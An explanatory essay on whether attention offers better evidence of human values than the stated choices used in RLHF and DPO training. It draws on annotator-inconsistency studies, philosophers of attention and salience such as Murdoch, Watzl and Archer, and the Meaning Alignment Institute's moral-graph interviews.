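# Measuring human values through attention instead of stated choices

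## Values, preferences and attention, and what AI training measures now

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so developers use a substitute and collect large numbers of people's answers about which of two chatbot responses they prefer. Critics doubt that those answers capture what people care about. One alternative is to look at attention, which is how the mind prioritizes some things over others in perception or thought. What a person notices, looks at and keeps returning to might be evidence of what matters to them. Whether it is good evidence depends on some distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

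### A choice of doctor

A value is something a person believes is worth caring about for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. For example, a patient may value having a say in her own treatment. She ranks Dr. Osei, who talks through the options, above Dr. Lind, who doesn't. That ranking is a preference, which may or may not express a value (she could have ranked Osei first because his office is nearer). When she ticks Osei's name on the clinic's questionnaire, she makes a stated choice, which is an answer a person deliberately gives when asked. The appointment she then books is an observed choice.

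People's preferences and choices often differ. She may prefer Osei but book Lind because Osei has no free slot for two months, and anyone who saw only the booking would conclude that she prefers Lind. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects this to the attitude-behaviour gap in psychology, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. Circumstances limit people's choices, or people give up one thing they value for another, and an onlooker sees only the result.

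### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that first learn to continue text. Many of the requests users make have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Developers who want a model to write the better poem have to ask people which one that is.

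Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually goes. A model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a human labeler picks one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$, so that the scores predict the picks. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links the two:

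$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If one scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people pick that answer 73% of the time, rising to 95% for a 3-point lead. In the last stage, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as.

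Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the known solution to that last stage. For any reward, the best chatbot satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot produces the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the chatbot can learn straight from the picks by minimising

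$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $s$ is what remains of the score above once $Z(x)$ is gone: $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the chatbot is than the starting model to produce that answer. Each update makes the chosen answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the chatbot currently ranks the wrong way round.

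*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still presents RLHF and DPO side by side. DPO is simpler to run, but both methods learn from the same evidence, which is a prompt, two answers and a pick. Their predictions depend only on the difference between the answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every prediction the same. A pick between two dreadful answers can therefore leave the same record as a pick between two superb ones. The data show which answer won, but not how good it was or why it won.

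### Why the picks are a doubtful measure of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mainly objects that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. A preference is only an ordering of two options, and the same ordering can stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement. People construct these orderings from their reasons and values, by applying concepts such as honesty or health to the case at hand. The paper proposes to model this in three steps: a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs the evaluations against each other, and decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. Someone torn between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom, for example, may have no ranking of the two. A labeler who has to pick will still pick one, and the recorded choice won't show that the ranking was missing.

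It is also hard to predict what a person would want in a new case without knowing the reasons for their past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. Her choices fit a preference for explanation and a preference for family medicine equally well. The researchers showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user in which a value and a surface feature, such as a formal style, always went together. They then separated the two and asked which option the user would take. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine did worse than chance. The models saw the choices in the prompt and were not trained further on them, so the test measures what models infer from choices, and RLHF could in principle do better.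 But DPO or a reward model would still have to learn from the same ambiguous choices.

An answer may also have no preference behind it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) start from survey research by Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper divides the responses of annotators, the people who rate or compare outputs for training, into four kinds. A genuine preference is a real attitude that reflects the annotator's values or tastes. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out, and it can change with the wording or the day. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, such as an annotator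 misreading the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted the cases by kind.

| Kind of response | One person's scores for one reply | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a stock greeting in reply to "Hello" | 25 |
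| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person | 1 |

All 44 cases had scores that already disagreed, which excludes most stable preferences, so the 57% figure does not mean that 57% of training data is noise. The sorting also depends on content. A swing in scores counts as a non-attitude when the material offers no plausible basis for a preference, so an erratic score for a greeting will almost always be classified that way.

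The evidence is stronger on how often the swings occur. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a request is, ratings of equivalent requests in different words were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrasing of it.

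These swings may not average out over enough people, as purely random ones would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and when Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether such filtering yields a better reward model.

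Both datasets consist of scores, while the training described above uses picks between two answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes picks as often easier and more reliable for people to give, but they can also be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed the answers of 404 people who chose, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes human judgements in RLHF as survey measurements, which reflect the interface as well as the person.

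Alignment researchers have mostly not asked what these choices are supposed to measure. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, yet 90% treated values as measurable. These figures are uncertain, partly because readers often disagreed about whether a paper defined value. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time, but the average kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. The search also started from four well-known papers, at least three of them on training from human feedback, which tilts the sample towards preferences. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, only a minority of papers seem to say what they mean by "values". Some developers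 have been candid that they target preferences. Smart and colleagues quote one of the founding RLHF papers, which describes its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its own labelers and researchers.

The comparisons are still useful where one answer is plainly better than the other. In those cases, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably exist and that the picks capture them. The comparisons are less reliable on contested material, such as political neutrality, harm or emotional support, where the link to values matters most. Human picks may also become less important as developers turn to AI judges and to tasks with checkable answers, but someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable.

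### Three things that go by the name of attention

Attention might provide evidence from earlier in the process. If the three-step picture of evaluating, weighing and deciding is roughly right, a person has to take something into account before she can weigh it, and what she takes into account may be visible even when the final ranking doesn't show it. But "attention" covers three kinds of evidence that have little in common.

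One is what people report. The patient could say that when she chooses a doctor, she pays attention to whether he mentions alternatives. This is an attentional policy, a criterion that a person says they attend to when making a certain kind of choice. Researchers have collected such policies in interviews and linked them into a network called a moral graph. A policy gives more information than a choice because it includes a reason. But it is still an answer to a question, and a person who has never thought about how she chooses doctors can make up a policy as easily as a rating.

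An eye tracker records fixations, the short periods when the eyes rest on one spot, and dwell time, the total time a person spends looking at, or staying on, an item. Software can log mouse movement and viewing time without special equipment. These records are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour captured while people use a system rather than answers they give. Some researchers have built gaze into reward models. Nobody has to ask the patient anything, which removes the pressure to produce an opinion. But her eyes can rest on a paragraph while her mind is elsewhere, and four seconds on Dr. Lind's photograph could mean that she is interested, that she is confused, or that he resembles someone she knows. Her eyes also go to whatever is salient. Salience is the degree to which something, such as a flashing banner, draws a person's attention without their deciding to attend to it.

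Another kind of attention is a lasting disposition to notice certain things. Over the years, the patient notices doctors who talk over people, whether at her mother's bedside or in a television drama, without trying to. People mean this kind of attention when they call someone attentive to others' feelings, and of the three kinds it seems the closest to a value. It is also the hardest to observe, because an eye tracker can't record a disposition. Researchers have to infer it from many episodes and decide which episodes count. So a finding that gaze predicts a purchase is not yet evidence about what a person is disposed to notice in life.

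### Nothing to check against

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same result for the same person, and its validity, which is how well it captures what they mean to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues show that a measure can be reliable without being valid. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give steady scores week after week, but those scores don't measure emotional support, if that is what the developer wanted to know about. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem. Gaze data can have the same problem. If someone always looks first at the top left of a page, their first glances will be consistent but will reflect the page's layout rather than their values.

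People change their minds, which complicates reliability. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought, and their choices fit both explanations. An alignment method should ignore fatigue but respect a change of mind, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that doing so would require data on people's reasons.

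Validity is harder to establish because of the criterion problem. An engineer can check a new thermometer against a trusted one, whose reading serves as the criterion. There is no agreed measure of a person's true values, so it is unclear what an attention measure should match.

It is hard to check a measure of values based on attention against stated choices, because doubts about stated choices are the reason for looking at attention. If gaze agreed with them perfectly, it would add nothing, and where it disagreed, nobody could say which was wrong. Observed behaviour alone is no better as a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even with a bias towards simple explanations, behaviour cannot separate a person who pursues her preferences from one who works against them. Researchers therefore need an assumption about how people err that comes from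 outside the data. Philosophers and economists also speak of ideal preferences, which Li describes as the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. Those may be the right target, but no one can observe them.

Researchers are left with indirect checks. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a genuine preference is stable over time and across wordings, predicts actual choices, and fits the person's related attitudes. The test that Ashkinaze and colleagues devised suggests another check, in which researchers separate a value from whatever usually accompanies it and see which one the measure follows. For example, a researcher could show the patient a cardiologist who explains everything and a family doctor who explains nothing. If her stated policy, her gaze and her booking all favour the cardiologist, each reading lends the others some support, though larger type on the cardiologist's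 profile could have swayed both her gaze and her booking. If her gaze goes to the family doctor instead, the researcher has to decide whether it reflects something she had not admitted or just a brighter photograph. To decide, the researcher needs a prior view of how attention relates to caring.

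## Murdoch's mother-in-law and the argument that noticing shows caring

Several philosophers have argued that what people notice expresses what they care about. Iris Murdoch, an Irish-British philosopher and novelist, gave the best-known example in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay that first appeared in The Yale Review in 1964 and later opened her book *The Sovereignty of Good*. In it, a mother, M, dislikes her daughter-in-law, D. She finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always juvenile, and she feels her son has married beneath him. But M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully towards D and lets none of this show.

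After a while M admits that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she resolves to look again. Reflecting more carefully, she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish. M's conduct was faultless from the start and doesn't change. Murdoch suggests imagining that the couple have emigrated, or that D has died, so that the whole change takes place in M's mind.

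### A change that leaves no trace in behaviour

Murdoch was arguing against a view of moral life that she found in Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of her time. On that view, an act has to bring about some recognisable change in the world, and private thoughts count only as shadows of acts. Murdoch compared it to shopping, where a person walks in, looks over the goods objectively and makes a choice. M makes the same choices throughout, so the view cannot account for what happened to her. Murdoch insisted that M has still been doing something worthwhile.

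A defender of the picture could say that M's new view is still a fact about behaviour, because she would now say different things about D if she spoke her mind. Murdoch replied that this could be true even if nothing had happened in M's mind in the meantime. Her reply defends the idea of inner activity, but a researcher who only wants to detect the change could give M a questionnaire before and after it. Her answers would show the change if they were frank, but if she answered as politely as she behaves, she would rate D highly both times. So the example is a stronger objection to inferring values from conduct than to asking people about them.

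The example also gives less support for measuring attention than it first seems to. M probably thought about D a good deal while she resented her, so a log of how often D came to mind might look much the same before and after M's view of her changed. Murdoch took "attention" from the French philosopher Simone Weil and used it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", preferring a neutral word such as "looking" for everything else. An eye tracker records only looking, so someone would still have to judge whether the gaze was just. Murdoch granted that some people would say M deludes herself, since M might not want to think her son had made a mistake.

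Murdoch also argued, independently of the details of M's case, that people can choose only within the world they can see, and that countless small acts of attention build up that world. By the time someone faces a hard choice, "most of the business of choosing is already over". Recording only the choice therefore misses the acts of attention that led to it.

### Attention as an ordering

In *The Ethics of Attention*, Sebastian Watzl asks readers to suppose that they know only these facts about a woman's attention: what she focuses on and how much, what tends to grab her attention, what never does, and how well she can control all this. They don't know what she believes, wants, perceives or feels. Watzl claims that they would still learn a good deal about her character and values from these facts alone.

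The theory behind this claim appears in an earlier version of *The Ethics of Attention*. Watzl holds that to attend is to regulate a priority structure, an ordering of the parts of a person's ongoing mental life by their priority to her. If she is following the drums at a concert, hearing them ranks above hearing the guitar solo, which ranks above seeing the rest of the audience. The order keeps changing through a mixture of passive salience, when something pulls her attention, and active guidance, as when she decides to listen for the drums.

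Watzl separates the order of a person's mental states from the order of the things they are about. The first determines the second, but the second is less detailed. Someone can attend most to another person's kindness by watching it, remembering it or imagining it, and a list of the things she attends to would not show which. An eye tracker records, at best, part of that list. Watzl adds that the order of things probably has no units. The woman attends to the drums more than to the solo, but it makes no sense to say that she attends to them twice as much. Dwell time does have units, since four seconds is twice two. If Watzl is right, a researcher who treats double the dwell time as double the attention is adding an assumption.

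The imagined record is also much richer than anything a sensor could collect. It covers thoughts as well as sights, and it already separates what grabbed the woman's attention from what she chose to focus on. To show how central attention is, Watzl lists research linking it to decisions, self-control, perception, memory and emotion. This research is good evidence that attention shapes how people think and act, but weaker evidence that anyone could read values from attention, because something can influence every decision a person makes without reflecting what she values. Watzl mainly wants to establish that philosophers should study the norms of attention as seriously as the norms of belief, and showing that attention shapes thought and action is enough for that.

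Wayne Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, starts from what attention is for. He builds on the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that attention involves withdrawing from some things in order to deal effectively with others. Wu defends a modest version of this idea:

> If a person selects X to guide a response, then she attends to X.

The condition fits the standard experiments. In dichotic listening, people hear two streams of speech and repeat one aloud, which they can do only by selecting that stream. In a study of inattentional blindness, people counting one group's passes of a ball select the ball and may miss a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers even attribute attention to bees, whose brains have no neocortex, because bees can respond selectively to a location.

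The philosopher Denis Buehler objects that people can select something without attending to it. He cites the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second target soon afterwards. Joo and colleagues found in 2009 that people could still tell which of two groups of circles had the larger average size when the groups appeared during the blink. Buehler concludes that they selected the average without attention. Wu answers that only focused attention was missing and that the participants spread their attention over the whole group. If so, people can attend to the overall look of a scene without attending to any one item in it, and a list of fixations would be a poor record of that kind of attention.

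On Wu's account, attention also depends on what a person is doing. The participants who counted passes attended to a ball because a researcher told them to, so their attention isn't evidence that they care about balls. The patient choosing a doctor may look longest at an address because she is copying it onto a form. An observer therefore has to know the task to infer a value from attention. Attention given freely should reveal more about a person's values than attention given under instruction, but it still serves some purpose that the observer may have to guess.

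### From noticing to caring

Watzl retells an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are riding the subway, and both are aware of a woman carrying a heavy shopping bag. Her discomfort is salient to Joan but not particularly to John. Blum thinks this difference matters morally, apart from anything they do next, and that if John is generally like this, his character has a defect.

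Angela Smith gave an influential defence of this view in her 2005 paper *Responsibility for Attitudes*. She argues that what people notice and neglect has a rational connection to what they regard as important. She contrasts noticing with the nausea that someone feels before giving a talk. The nausea may come from the thought that the talk is important and could go wrong, but it is only an effect of that thought. Because noticing is rationally connected to a person's judgements about what matters, others can fairly criticise her for what she notices even though she never decided to notice it. Smith applies this to a person who grew up in a deeply racist community. His upbringing may explain what he notices, and he may not be to blame for becoming someone who notices it, but he is still responsible for noticing it. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Neil Levy classes Smith as an attributionist,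 someone who holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their stance on questions of value.

Sophie Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, asks what salience would have to be for such criticism to make sense. Her main example is a blind date in which the diner is so taken with the date's good looks that they don't notice the date talking endlessly about accomplishments, asking no questions and being rude to the waiter. A friend might say that the diner should have noticed. But nobody can decide to find something salient the way they can decide to raise an arm. Archer compares this with belief. People can't believe things at will either, but they are still answerable for their beliefs, because a belief is a person's own judgment about what is true. If salience is likewise a person's judgment about what matters, people can be answerable for what they find salient too. She then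 considers three accounts of how salience is connected to a person's judgment about what matters.

On the *naive constitutive view*, the salience of the date's looks is itself the diner's judgement, at that moment, that they matter. An observer who knew what was salient would know the judgement without further inference, but only for that one evening. Archer thinks this is too little, because how harshly people criticise the diner depends on whether the lapse was typical.

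The *separate states view* treats salience as only a pull on attention. The pull reveals something about the diner because it comes from a lasting evaluation, perhaps that good looks are very important, which gives the diner a good or bad reason for it. Archer says that Smith appears to hold a version of this view. If the view is right, salience would bring an observer closer to the diner's lasting values, but the inference would be riskier, because the observer has to reason from an effect back to its cause and a few glasses of wine could have had the same effect. Archer's own objection is about blame. The friend is criticising the diner for being shallow on this occasion, but the separate states view can explain only a criticism of the general attitude that the occasion revealed.

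Archer prefers the *sophisticated constitutive view*, which combines the other two. On this view, salience is a judgement about what matters in the situation, and it grows out of a general outlook that stays partly unformed until a situation gives it shape. She quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who denied that people's concerns form a complete and consistent system and borrowed Aristotle's image of a lead ruler that bends to fit the stone. An observer could then learn one judgement from each episode and sketch the outlook from many, but could not recover a full ranking of the diner's values, because no such ranking exists. This makes it hard to turn attention into the kind of score that a reward model produces, because those scores rank every pair of options.

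All three accounts assume that people may legitimately hold each other to account for what they notice. Archer starts from this assumption and works back to what salience must be like. Where such criticism is unfair, her argument gives no reason to think that salience expresses a judgement, and an observer can't use it to identify the unfair cases.

### How salience changes what a choice reveals

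Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, agree that what people find salient reveals what they care about. They add that salience affects how far people act on their concerns. They start from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, whom a passer-by could save by ruining some expensive clothes. A person who watched the child drown would seem monstrous, but most people who fail to donate the money that would save a distant child don't, although just as much is at stake.

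Chappell and Yetter-Chappell explain the difference by a limit on how much people can feel at once. Many of a person's concerns stay dormant until something activates them. The sight of the drowning child would activate any concern the passer-by had, so failing to help shows that there was very little. A distant child's need is easier to overlook, so failing to donate is weaker evidence that someone doesn't care. They point to Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants were less willing to give someone what they believed were electric shocks when that person was closer to them. A refusal to help is strong evidence of indifference only when the need was vivid, so anyone inferring values from choices should want to know what was salient at the time.

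The paper also distinguishes between finding something salient and spending time on it. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell think that being modest means not finding your own merits especially salient. They imagine that a demon will blow up the world unless Dale dwells on his accomplishments every evening. Dale does so, but it takes hard work and feels unnatural. He may still be modest, though his total dwell time would make him look vain. It would be more useful to record what Dale thinks about when he isn't being forced to think about his accomplishments.

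What stands out to people can also differ from what they believe. In an episode of the sitcom *Friends*, Joey asks Chandler whether a new acting job will be his big break, and Chandler immediately says no. Some philosophers take Joey's hurt feelings to show that friends should believe better of each other than the evidence supports. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell think Joey can expect only that his talents stand out to Chandler more than his failings do. Chandler could then feel hopeful at first, weigh the odds and still conclude that the answer is no. So when a person's attention and her stated judgement disagree, neither has to be false or insincere, because her attention may show affection that doesn't change her assessment of the facts.

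### Alarms, unwashed hands and a contemptuous teenager

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Applied to attention, the relevant quantity is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{she attends to it} \mid \text{it matters to her})}{P(\text{she attends to it} \mid \text{it does not matter to her})}$$

An observer learns more from her attention the further the ratio rises above 1, but learns nothing from it if the ratio is exactly 1, however long her attention lasts.

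Watzl gives an example in which the ratio is close to 1. A fire alarm captures a woman's attention even though she knows that someone is only testing it. Archer offers two possible replies. The first distinguishes a thin sense of salience, in which something merely stands out, from a thick sense, in which it stands out because the person judges that it matters. The second denies that the alarm is properly salient, because anyone who can hear it is forced to notice it. Archer also considers the suggestion that the alarm does matter, since nobody can get on with anything until it stops. But it matters in that way only because it already dominates the woman's attention, so its dominance can't consist in her judging that it matters.

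Archer doesn't choose between the two replies. Either may be enough to defend the theory, but neither helps an observer much. To tell thick salience from thin, the observer would have to know whether the woman judges that the alarm matters, which is what her attention was supposed to reveal. Comparing her with other people would help more. If everyone in the building attends to the alarm, an observer learns nothing about her in particular from her attention to it. The same comparison could correct for an editor's influence. *Salience Perspectives*, a Cambridge thesis, considers two newspaper articles that contain the same information under different headlines, which make different parts stand out. A reader's interest is more informative when it differs from that of others who read the same version.

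That correction fails for a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Archer describes a parent who can't concentrate on their child's story about a day at school because they keep thinking that they haven't washed their hands in the last half hour. People with the disorder often have what psychiatrists call good insight, so the parent understands that the hands don't really matter and that the child does. Archer sees three ways to describe this. The parent may hold two conflicting judgements at once, may swing between them, or may find that the hands stand out, as the alarm does, without judging that they matter.

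This case is harder for measurement than the alarm. Most people in the room would not be thinking about the parent's hands, so the preoccupation would look personal. It would probably also recur from week to week, and so pass a test of reliability. A researcher with only the record of attention would conclude, with growing confidence, that this parent values clean hands above the child. The parent knows that this is wrong, but the researcher can learn that only by asking. Laboratory experiments have also found that attention does not always match value, in people with and without a disorder.

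Watzl discusses Nicolas Bommarito's example of a teenager who, under the influence of Nietzsche, pays attention to his parents' support but takes it as evidence of how disgustingly weak they are. A grateful child would attend to the same support. Watzl sees two ways to respond. One is to say that gratitude requires both attention and the right emotions, so the teenager has one ingredient of it. The other is to say that attending with spite is a different manner of attending, which contributes nothing to gratitude. On either view, a record of what the teenager attends to would leave out his contempt.

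His attention shows that his parents' help matters to him, since an indifferent teenager would hardly notice it. It doesn't show whether he loves or hates the help. Likewise, D could occupy M's thoughts as much in the resentful years as in the fond ones. Researchers would have to learn whether a feeling is good or bad from something else, such as what the person says or how her face looks. If they mistook attention for approval, they would give people more of what those people despise.

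The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of attention as a lack of value. Archer points out that a person's partner may matter more to her than anyone else and yet seldom be the most salient thing in her day. An acquaintance who is speaking is more salient than a partner sitting silently beside her, and the work she has to finish that day often is too. Archer suggests that the partner's place in her life is like a hinge, and that other concerns can take over her attention because this one is settled. Her attention to something so secure might increase only when it is threatened, and a record of what she attended to in a calm month would then badly understate its importance.

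People infer a lack of caring from a lack of attention, though somewhat reluctantly. The University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it* reports research in which people made excuses for someone who had forgotten them. These excuses damaged the relationship less than explanations such as "she isn't invested", but the forgotten person still felt less important to the forgetter. Participants made such excuses even for strangers in case studies, where they had no relationship to protect and the researchers had stated that the forgetter paid attention to other people.

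The excuses are sometimes correct. Archer notes that it might be unreasonable to expect an employee with a particular form of autism to notice the boss's bad mood, however much the employee cares about keeping the job. *Vigilance and Control*, a paper on people who fail to do something without realising it, lists Smith among the philosophers who trace such lapses to an objectionable level of care. Its own account starts from cognitive control and how people manage information. If lapses come from those sources, someone may forget an errand because their memory is overloaded, and the lapse would then reveal nothing about what they value.

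Failing to notice something can even express a value. Archer imagines a wealthy host whose money is all that others in the room can think about, while one guest notices only the host's warmth. That guest seems praiseworthy for missing what everyone else sees. Modesty, as Chappell and Yetter-Chappell describe it, is similar because it consists largely in not dwelling on certain things. An observer who ranked the guest's concerns by attention would correctly place money near the bottom. But the guest's pattern of attention would look the same if the guest had never learned that the host was rich.

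### Grief and the history behind attention

Grief complicates the link between attention and value over longer periods. Juliette Vazard's *Attending with Feeling* (2026) asks what has gone wrong when an emotion fixes someone's attention on the wrong thing, and its conference abstract sets out two rival answers. Peet and Pitcovski try to explain why grief rightly fades over the years, although the loss that justifies it is permanent. They argue that a bereaved person gains more and more practical reasons to attend to other parts of life, so it becomes rational to think of the dead less often. If they are right, a widow's attention to her late husband can decline for decades even though he matters to her as much as before.

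Vazard objects that this treats attention too much as a matter of which thoughts come up. She argues that a thought of the dead holds a person's attention because it moves them emotionally, and that being sad about a loss is itself a way of seeing it as something that calls for attention. She also agrees with the philosopher Oded Na'aman that whether grief is fitting depends on its place in a longer process. Intense sadness may be fitting at first but become unfitting if it never makes room for acceptance, gratitude or a renewed interest in the world.

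Moonyoung Song gives the other answer, arguing that one function of emotions is salience-tracking, or directing attention to what is objectively most important in a situation. A bereaved person's grief may be entirely justified by the loss and still fail to serve this function if it keeps the person from noticing the living people who need them. On Song's account, a strong emotional pull would be a fallible indicator of real importance.

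Vazard denies that emotions have this function. She argues that the failure in Song's example need not be a failure of knowledge and may instead be moral or practical. Often the problem is also less the person's grief than the absence of another emotion, such as concern for a child in the next room. Vazard therefore assesses sensibilities instead of single emotions. Sensibilities are her term for the lasting patterns of concern that make someone responsive to some features of a situation and not others. She takes from Wu the idea that people constantly have to select what to respond to. Emotions bias this selection by making their objects seem urgent, and sensibilities, which are shaped by a person's history, help determine which emotion prevails.

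Vazard denies that emotional attention tracks what is important in the situation, but her account still supports this literature's main inference, that such attention reflects what the person is disposed to care about. This holds only if the evidence covers a long enough period to reveal the person's sensibility. A few minutes of gaze data would be a very small sample of that sensibility.

A person can still reject her own sensibility. Watzl describes an evaluator who reads job applications with an unconscious prejudice. She dwells on the strengths in some candidates' CVs and the weaknesses in others', depending on the candidate's group. Her attention reveals something real and lasting about her, and Smith would probably hold her responsible for it. But she may sincerely believe that group membership shouldn't matter, in which case the pattern doesn't express one of her values. To find out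 whether she stands by the pattern, a researcher would have to show it to her and ask.

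## Interviews about what people attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) of the Meaning Alignment Institute tried interviewing people on a large scale about what they attend to when they choose. They wanted an alignment target, a data structure that developers could turn into a goal for training a model. A chatbot conducts the interviews, and a language model condenses the answers into short cards. Participants then judge which cards express wiser values, and their judgements link the cards into a network called the moral graph.

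### Criteria that matter for their own sake

The method's idea of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. As Klingefjord and colleagues read him, he held in a 1977 essay that values are a language people use to evaluate options, as noble or drab, for example. Following him, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Suppose a woman is looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with a close friend. She wants one that is open and that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

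The researchers then connect criteria to attention, drawing on theories that treat a choice as a series of small decisions in which a person keeps or drops an option because of some criterion. What she attends to while choosing should therefore correspond to her criteria, and each criterion she attends to is called an attentional policy. A policy is *constitutive* if she considers attending to that thing part of living well. They finally define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in one kind of choice.

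A value in this sense is much more specific than a word like "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues give three example cards that could all be called "honesty".

| Card | What the person tries to do | Some of what they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match claims to the evidence and update readily | Doubts about their methods; the line between fact and speculation |
| Honest Exchange | Speak carefully and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasings; openings for the other person to share what they know |
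| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with their authentic self, even when it's hard | Bodily sensations of openness or constriction; chances to speak from the heart |

Two people who both tick "honesty" on a questionnaire could want very different chatbots. Someone with the first card would want a chatbot to state its uncertainty, which someone with the third might find evasive. The cards show this difference, which a choice between two answers usually would not. They also cover doubts and bodily sensations, which are private, so no eye tracker can record them and nobody can check them directly.

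### The interview

Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its response, and a GPT-4 chatbot then questioned them.

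The chatbot usually began by asking participants what they paid attention to when making choices guided by the value they had in mind. If someone replied with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time the person had lived by the value or, if no story came to mind, about someone they admired and what that person would attend to. The chatbot was then instructed to check that the policies mattered to the participant for their own sake, and not just as a means to something else. A separate prompt turned the remaining policies into a values card with a title, a summary and a list of the policies, and the participant could ask for changes.

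The questions can turn a slogan into criteria that people on both sides of an argument can use. Klingefjord and colleagues report criteria from the abortion scenario such as whether the advice encourages the girl to make her own choice, and whether it helps her find people with more life experience to talk to. They class the first as an alternative to "pro-choice" and the second as an alternative to following a religious leader, but a chatbot could satisfy both in a single reply.

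In the one interview they publish in full, however, the chatbot contributes a lot. A woman begins by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asks about a difficult decision of her own, she recalls thinking in college that she was pregnant. She says she would have had an abortion then because she was more concerned about herself, but that she now thinks of how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot offers her a card titled "Religious Adherence". The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned, and omits her concern for how others would feel.

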